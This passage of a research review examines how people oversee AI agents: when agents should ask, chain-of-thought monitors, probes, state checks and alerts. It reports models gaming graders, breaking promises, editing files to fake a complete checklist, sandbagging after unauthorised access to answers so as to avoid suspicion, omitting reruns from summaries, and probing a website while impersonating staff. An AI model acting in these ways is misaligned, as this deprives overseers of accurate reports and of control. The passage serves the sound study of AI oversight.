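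The outcome changes if both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a serious problem. The question then raises the executive's estimate of the chance of a bug from 30% to 100%. An executive who cares about reliability stops the change, so the team loses 100 instead of 840. The agent doesn't know whether this executive would accept the login failures to get the performance, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that they care about reliability is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. The executive's original 30% estimate no longer affects whether the agent should ask, because asking reveals the bug.

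A question gives the executive this information only if the agent asks selectively. If it asked about sound and faulty changes alike, their estimate would stay at 30% and they would approve every time. Permission prompts for routine commands, which users nearly always approve, have this weakness. Tong recommends designing the interface so that questions are credible, or rare enough to be informative.

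Over repeated rounds, an executive who ignores the questions can still learn from the results. If the agent keeps proposing the same kind of harmful change, the number of rounds before the executive begins to intervene is roughly

rounds ≈ L ÷ η

where L measures how far the executive's current estimate is from the 34% threshold, and η is the average amount of information in each visible outcome. Tong's outcome probabilities come from a warehouse robot with the same payoffs. With those probabilities, a single harmful round would push the estimate over the threshold, at an average cost of 840. But if harmful changes look the same as sound ones afterwards, η is zero and the executive never learns. Experience therefore corrects an overseer's trust only when the harm eventually reaches them through some channel.

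The analysis is mathematical, and its clearest results apply to a single decision with two kinds of executive and two kinds of proposal. Its most important assumption is that the agent and the executive want the same outcome. Training on feedback from evaluators with a partial view could make that assumption false. If evaluators gave 0 to a task that the agent stopped to report a problem, and 0.9 to one that it finished silently, the agent would learn not to report problems. Developers who want credible warnings would have to reward the agent for giving them, even when a warning leaves the task unfinished.

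### Evidence from trained models

Lang and Forré summarise several experiments from 2024 in which training produced behaviour that misled an evaluator. In one, by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, by Denison and colleagues, a language model made a checklist appear complete by changing a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge. Wen and colleagues found that language models could mislead real people with limited time or expertise about the quality of answers and programs.

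The ghost and checklist experiments are direct evidence about missing channels because the evaluators didn't receive some of the information, although those evaluators were simulated. The experiment with real people mostly concerns attention and skill, since the participants had the material and a more expert person with more time might have found the errors.

More recently, researchers have studied whether training makes models pay attention to the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. This is hard to measure because a model aiming for the grader's approval and one aiming for what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved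 at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

The team trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish without it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

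| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the larger change was the drop to 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. That drop occurred even though the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

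Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later versions had simply learned the documents' contents better. They used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's preference conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership preferred, or with what a fictional EU law required. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferred style as training went on. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other authorities. Better learning of the documents is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some of the tests.

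Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also responded more to the grader than the ordinary versions did. In one style test, the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. The increase was smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

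This evidence is limited because the trend comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the team didn't intend. Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the percentages don't measure how often a released model would break a promise.

Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed the grader rewarded but didn't vary what it could see. Their results therefore don't show that a missing channel caused the models to follow the grader, or that a fuller view would have prevented it. A model that follows its grader may cause no trouble where the grader sees everything relevant and rewards the right things, but the danger is that it may behave differently where it believes the grader can't see. The researchers expect this kind of failure but didn't test for it in these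 experiments.

They do cite a case that comes closer, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model adjusted its work to what a checker would notice. We can't tell from one case how common this is, or whether a partial view during training led to it.

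A direct test would train copies of the same model with evaluators who saw different shares of the record, and count the hidden errors. Li and colleagues did part of this. They trained small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, as agents for role-play, search and online shopping. A second model, the monitor, read the full record and flagged deception, and a third checked the monitor's claims. Confirmed deception reduced the agent's reward. In role-play, this method reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative. It also beat the best alternatives at completing tasks without deception, by 15% in search and 40% in shopping. It still helped when the monitor was clearly less capable than the agent.

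The penalty may account for some of the improvement. In the worked example, if the agent lost 1 point for a silent failure that the check caught, instead of scoring 0, the check would have to catch only about 26% of such failures instead of 56%. Li and colleagues changed both what the training process could detect and how severely it punished deception, so their results don't isolate the effect of a fuller view. Their monitor also depends on the record, so it might detect nothing in a case like the abandoned support customer's, and the agent would keep its full reward.

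## What could stand in for the signals that agents' overseers lack

Proposals for helping people oversee AI agents fall into four groups. Some researchers think overseers could learn more from the existing record, particularly from the reasoning that models write down before they act. Others want new sources of information, such as independent checks of a system's state or measurements inside the model. Interface designers mostly turn the record into summaries, risk indicators and alerts. The fourth approach is to accept that overseers won't see some results, and to limit what an agent may do in those cases. A company can combine all four, but they reflect different views on whether overseers lack information or lack the time to use it.

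### Reading the existing record

The record often contains the evidence already. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported its project had no login setup for npm, a tool that installs software packages. The agent had earlier opened a source file that included this setup before the installation command. A reviewer who compared the report with that file could have found the mistake without any new source of information.

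Such comparisons are hard work, even for people who know that something went wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators went through 50 failed agent runs, 1,373 steps in all, and marked the steps that contained errors. The paper measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The resulting kappa was 0.538, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark a fifth of the steps as errors. They would agree on 68% of steps by chance, and a kappa of 0.538 would raise that to about 85%. But when one of them marked a step as an error, the other would have marked it only about 63% of the time.

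Software can do some of the reading, and it may have more to read than a list of actions. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a *chain of thought*. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that automated monitors should read this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. The paper's contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They note that models caught exploiting flaws in their training or following a malicious website's instructions have often written down what they were doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

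Part of their argument is that models have to write their reasoning down when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a written token. Roughly,

longest possible sequence of steps = number of layers × number of tokens written

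Suppose a model has 100 layers. If it answers immediately, it can carry out about 100 steps in sequence, but if it first writes 1,000 tokens, it can carry out up to 100,000. It would therefore have to work out a plan that needs several hundred sequential steps partly in text. Models also tend to write down their reasoning when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider that tendency less dependable.

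The argument doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the text or that the text will include the incriminating reasoning. Some harmful actions need very little reasoning. An agent that follows instructions in hidden text to enter a password on a fake login page might need no plan. Korbak and colleagues accept these limits and recommend monitoring as an additional layer of safety.

They also warn that developers could easily lose this channel. A model rewarded only for correct results might drift away from readable English, and one rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning might learn to write it while doing something else, much as an agent can learn to keep errors out of a log. New designs might also let models reason at length in internal numbers without writing anything. They therefore ask developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results and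 consider them when deciding whether to release the model.

Two papers from October 2025 took this further. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes scoring reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can produce the scores from a published prompt, so developers can track them easily. The scores are only proxies, because a model could score well on both with reasoning that didn't cause its answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* examines what a developer would need to show before relying on chain-of-thought monitoring in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. One requirement is evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. The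 paper concludes that the methods for a robust case still need significant development.

An agent's written reasoning, even when complete and honest, can include only what the agent knew. The agent that never scrolled through a site's appetizer recipes had no reason to write about the ones it missed. Written reasoning is most useful when the agent knew something its overseer didn't, such as why it chose an action or that it had guessed a price.

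### Opening new channels

An independent state check compares the system after an action with what the user asked for, without relying on the agent's account. One agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and a program that read the cart would have found the discrepancy. Another agent left one of 15 files unchanged, and a comparison of the files before and after would have shown only 14 changes. Neither check requires judging the agent's reasoning, but each covers only what someone thought to compare. The file comparison would miss the error if the agent had changed all 15 files but put the wrong text in every one.

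The comparison also needs a copy of the files from before the agent started, so someone has to plan it in advance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "observability debt" for a failure that is hard to diagnose because nobody recorded how one step depended on another. It suggests measuring the debt by how long people take to detect an error and how often they blame the wrong step.

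X-ray experiments run by a person and AI agents offer some evidence that an independent check finds different errors. According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors in three experiments and caught 41–48%, including many of its own. Among errors missed by whoever introduced them, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

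The person still missed most of the errors, detecting 12%, 12% and 26% of those introduced by a group of agents that the paper calls "cogs". The researchers inferred corrections from the recorded activity, so an error that nobody noticed probably isn't in the counts. X-ray physics also provides an unusually good test, because it limits what a correct result can look like, whatever the agent reports. Bookkeeping has a similar constraint, since money that leaves one account must arrive in another. A literature search or a customer conversation usually has nothing comparable.

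Measurements inside the model would be another kind of new channel. While a model works, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, **h**. Researchers can collect these lists from examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a simple detector called a probe:

score = **w** · **h** + b

Here **w** is a list of weights and b is a constant, chosen so that deceptive examples get high scores and honest ones get low scores. The probe can raise an alarm when a new score crosses a threshold. The score resembles a force sensor's reading more closely than a summary does, because the agent doesn't write it. But a high score means only that the model's internal state resembles the examples labelled deceptive, and a new kind of deception might not resemble them.

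In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought such methods would need further breakthroughs to become reliable tools for overseeing agents. They suggested checking internal measurements and written reasoning against each other, by testing whether the words a monitor treats as important also stand out inside the model. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given overseers an internal measurement and tested whether they caught more errors. Such a measurement would also describe only the model, so it couldn't show overseers how many strangers had downloaded a leaked report.

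### Summaries, risk indicators and alerts

A complete record of an agent's work is too long to read, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that an overseer needs an overview with easy access to the details. They tested several versions with employees of a large technology company. These included a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short written account that linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy and which assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people judged three completed answers with each display, and two of the three were wrong. In a later experiment, twelve other people compared the ordinary log with a redesigned one that included an improved checklist.

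| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 |
| Written account with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 |
| Ordinary log (later experiment) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 |
| Log with improved checklist (later experiment) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 |

These counts follow from the published percentages and average confidence ratings. In the first experiment, each display came with its own questions, so the checklist may have done better only because its questions were easier. The later experiment rotated the questions between displays, and the checklist's advantage in catching errors disappeared. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist, entirely because of two fewer false alarms.

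With the improved checklist, people who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary log. But the checklist also left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. In the first experiment, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart, which emphasised the process most, had the lowest detection rate.

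Participants could also use a web browser freely in the later experiment, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Even with this independent way to check the answers, participants still missed almost half of the errors, perhaps because they had only about five minutes for each answer.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on web pages with "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. On 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, partly because they stopped it whenever it did something unexpected. Stopping it also left some tasks unfinished. The interface showed the agent's written plan beside the live page. Eight participants said they often missed actions because they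 were switching between the two, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

An alert can signal when the overseer should look. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five AI models supervised recorded agent runs and could interrupt them. Replays measured how each interruption changed the result. On 87 runs, the two best supervisors, one of them the small open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage. Across all five supervisors, 21 of 149 judgments (14%) on runs that were going to succeed were false alarms. These did almost no harm to the results, because the agents carried on and still succeeded.

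False alarms cost more when a person has to answer them. Suppose 2% of runs go wrong and an alert catches 90% of those, both invented figures, while giving a false alarm on 14% of sound runs. The share of alerts that are real would be

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.14) = 12%

An overseer would find nothing wrong in almost nine out of ten alerts, and might soon start dismissing alerts. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise the share of alerts that are real to 48%.

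The absence of a warning or a passed check can also mislead overseers. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily identified faulty code when an automatic check failed and a comment described the problem. But one participant said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the coding agent to check its own work, which produced more on-screen activity but no independent evidence.

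An experiment by the research group Epoch AI gives the clearest evidence about summaries that agents write themselves. Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for a late stage of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a human-designed method that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human-designed method's improvement. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

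The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance produce a higher score. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

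Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reviewer who verified each sentence might have found little to object to. The transcripts were more revealing, because in them Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The experiment supports reading the full record rather than relying on the agent's summary. However, the researchers had to check every result, which loses much of the time a summary is supposed to save.

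### Sound and touch

No published test appears to have measured whether sound or touch helps people detect an AI agent's errors, although tools that turn an agent's activity into sound already exist. claude-sfx, a free program, plays a different sound for each kind of action by Claude Code. Radio Agent plays continuous music and interrupts it with spoken announcements when an agent finishes or fails. Neither product's website reports a trial.

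The closest experiment with an AI agent measured people's confidence in the agent, not their ability to detect its errors. In *AI at your Fingertips* (Zhao, Amores and colleagues, 2026), 11 people spoke commands to an agent through a ring, which gave three short clicks for success and four long buzzes for failure. With vibration alone, people were fairly sure that the agent had received a complex command (5.7 out of 7) but much less sure that it had carried it out correctly (3.7). Spoken updates raised the second rating to 5.5. People had trouble telling the vibrations apart, especially while simulating driving.

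The added confidence may not have been justified, since the study didn't test whether participants could distinguish good results from bad ones. A language model chose the success or failure signal by reading the agent's log, so an error missing from the log could still have produced the three clicks that signaled success. All participants also received vibration before sound.

Touch signals have helped people supervise vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored ground and aerial vehicles with a visual display, vibrating devices on the body, or both. They were more aware of the situation with vibration, alone or combined with the display, than with the display alone, and their workload didn't rise. But something must detect a hazard before such a signal can warn of it, and many agent errors have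 no detector.

Programmers seem to find sound useful mainly as a prompt to pay attention. Participants in *LipCoder* (2026) saw little value in hearing information they could see, because "reading is faster than listening", but short sounds could make them more vigilant. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), a programmer who relied on audio liked a continuous sound that ended when the coding assistant had finished. When the assistant worked as an agent, it could be in so many states that the sounds became harder to interpret, and one participant heard a notification but didn't know whether they had to run a command.

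Sound may be a good way to convey quantities that change continuously. *Real-time, EDM-inspired sonification of the activity of a supercomputer* (2026) describes how early computer engineers listened to their machines, and how later researchers turned processor activity into sound so that operators could hear uneven workloads and congested networks. An overseer might similarly hear an agent start to delete files at an unusual rate, but would not hear that a billing program ignores refunds, because it would sound the same as one that works.

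### Limiting what agents may do unseen

The case for limits is strongest where nobody can undo a harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* observes that restoring a system to an earlier state may not undo consequences outside it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. Someone who holds this view would let the agent work freely where its effects are visible and reversible, and elsewhere would require a person's approval or forbid the action.

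Agents can affect outsiders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reported three events in which agents in an outside evaluation probed the group's site and impersonated staff, though the agents accessed no private data. A better display might have helped the people running the evaluation stop the agents, but blocking the agents' access to uninvolved websites would have protected Epoch AI even if nobody was watching.

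A simple rule for deciding when to limit an agent compares the value of an action with

expected loss = chance of harm × size of harm × (1 − share of harm someone can undo in time)

In a hypothetical example, an agent saves $5 of work on each message it handles, with a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost $1,000. If it sends messages itself and nobody can undo the damage, the expected loss is $10 per message, which is more than it saves. If it only drafts them and a person prevents 80% of the damage by correcting the drafts, the expected loss falls to $2, so the company should let the agent draft but not send. People who used the ring reasoned similarly. One was content to let the agent message friends but would have been "very worried" about a message to a manager.

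The permission can be temporary. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* models a supervisor who moves work between a human-directed mode and an autonomous one, and decides how much effort to put into checking. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers did much of their oversight before an agent started, by planning the work with it and setting controls. Mitchell and colleagues favour adding friction at important steps, rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.

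A limit on what an agent can do, like the virtual wall around an artery, works without measuring the harm, but only for dangers that someone anticipated. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. At the offices of *The Wall Street Journal*, an improved version of the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A minimum price would have prevented the giveaway but not the fish order, which few people would have thought to write a rule against.

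### How far the surgical analogy holds

Force displays in surgery suggest that converting a missing signal into another form can help, particularly when the signal tracks the cause of the harm and the user knows what range is safe. A force sensor measures a physical quantity independently of the surgeon, so the surgeon's overconfidence doesn't change the reading. An agent's summary also converts what the overseer can't observe into another form, but the agent writes it, so whatever caused an error in its work may also affect how it describes that error.

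How much an overseer should learn from a report of success depends on how often the agent reports its failures. If p is the chance that a run fails and h is the share of failures the agent reports, then

chance of failure after a report of success = p(1 − h) ÷ (p(1 − h) + (1 − p))

Suppose 20% of runs fail and the agent never reports a success as a failure. If it reports 90% of its failures, a report of success lowers the chance of failure to 2.4%. If it reports half of them, the chance is 11%, and if it reports none, the chance remains 20%. An engineer can calibrate a force sensor by hanging a known weight on it, but measuring the share of failures an agent reports requires evidence from outside the agent's account to establish which runs really failed.

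A second AI model that reads the same log doesn't fully solve this, because it can't detect a failure that left no trace there.

Force also has a standard unit, the newton, which means the same on any thread. Surgeons lack established limits for most organs, but researchers can test materials to find the force that breaks them. Some effects of agents can be counted too, such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent, and a bar with a red zone could work for those. Most harms have no such scale. A risk indicator might show 7 out of 10 for both an email containing a customer's name and a doubtful change to login code, though the overseer would need to respond to them differently.

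People may disagree about whether an agent made an error, whereas the force at which tissue tears doesn't depend on the surgeon's preferences. One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that "probably good enough", but another user might have needed all six.

The most practical difference may be the delay in feedback. A surgeon with force feedback feels the effect of each movement at once and gets hundreds of chances in one operation to learn how a pull looks and feels. In Anthropic's first vending-machine experiment, Claude seemed to succeed at first, finding drinks that employees wanted, but by the end of the month it had lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An overseer who learns of a loss weeks later has trouble tracing it to a particular decision, and by then the agent may have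 repeated the mistake many times.

Faster feedback may help overseers improve. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their first three programs had been correct. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects the checks exposed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the experiment had no group without feedback.

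In other respects an agent's overseer is better off than a surgeon. Software can often run in a copy of the real system, pause before an important step or restore yesterday's files. A surgeon can't pause a tear or repeat the same pull on the same tissue to see what would have happened. The analogy with surgery therefore best supports independent checks of the system's state, which measure an action's effect directly, and gives little support to agents' summaries of their own work.

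### An experiment with planted failures

The existing user studies can't show whether overseers miss failures because they lack information or because they aren't paying attention, since the studies rarely vary whether the evidence is available. An experiment could separate these causes by showing many people identical recordings of agent runs, some with planted failures. Planting the failures also avoids the disagreement among annotators, because the researchers would know which runs had gone wrong.

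A test of substitute signals would need two kinds of silent failure. In a *transcript failure*, a careful reader could find the evidence in the record, such as a price the agent had guessed. In a *state failure*, an overseer could find the problem only by checking the system itself. Researchers could create a state failure by altering a tool to return its usual confirmation without saving the file. The agent would then report success based on the false confirmation.

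Every participant would have the transcript and, depending on the condition, the agent's summary, an independent state check, or both. The table gives the expected results if participants use each source sensibly.

| What the overseer sees | Transcript failure | State failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | Found by careful reading | Found only by a lucky guess |
| Transcript and summary | Found more quickly if the summary mentions it | Found only by a lucky guess |
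| Transcript and state check | Found by careful reading | Reported by the check |
| All three | Found more quickly if the summary mentions it | Reported by the check |

Results that differ from this table would be the most informative. If people caught fewer transcript failures when they had a state check, its reassuring result would have made them read less carefully. If they caught fewer with the summary, they would have relied on it in place of the transcript instead of using it to guide their reading. If they missed state failures that the check had reported, adding channels wouldn't be enough. The check should raise an occasional false alarm so that people can't succeed by copying its answer.

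The agent should write its own summaries, because summaries written by a researcher might be more candid. Some of the failures in the transcripts should be ones the agent noticed but left out of its summary, like the reruns in Epoch AI's experiment. Participants shouldn't have access to the live system, because they could then check its state themselves, as people with a browser could in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

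Each person might judge ten runs in each condition: two transcript failures, two state failures and six sound runs. At about four minutes a run, the pace in that study, all 40 runs would take two sessions of 80 minutes. Each run should appear in every condition, but to different people, because some failures are much easier to spot than others. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. The researchers should wait until the end to tell participants which judgments were right, because that feedback could improve later judgments.

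Half of the participants would be new to supervising agents, and the other half would do it regularly. The two groups should have similar skill at the underlying task. In the same study, programming skill predicted who fixed the defects, while experience with AI agents didn't, so a difference in skill between the groups could look like an effect of supervision experience.

The main measures would be detection, false alarms and time. A detection should count only if the participant identifies what went wrong, since someone who rejects every run would otherwise score 100%. To compare people with different levels of suspicion, researchers can combine the two rates:

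d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. An overseer who catches 70% of failures but rejects 30% of sound runs has a d′ of 1.05. One who catches 54% and rejects 8% has a d′ of 1.5, and is better at telling good runs from bad ones despite catching fewer failures. Time matters because a display that saves two minutes a run lets the same person review more runs, or review the doubtful ones for longer.

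The experiment would have to be much larger than its predecessors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of failures that overseers catch, researchers would need about 390 judgments of failed runs in each condition. If each person judges four failed runs per condition and the judgments are independent, that requires roughly 100 people. Testing whether new overseers gain 10 percentage points more from a display than experienced ones do would require about four times as many.
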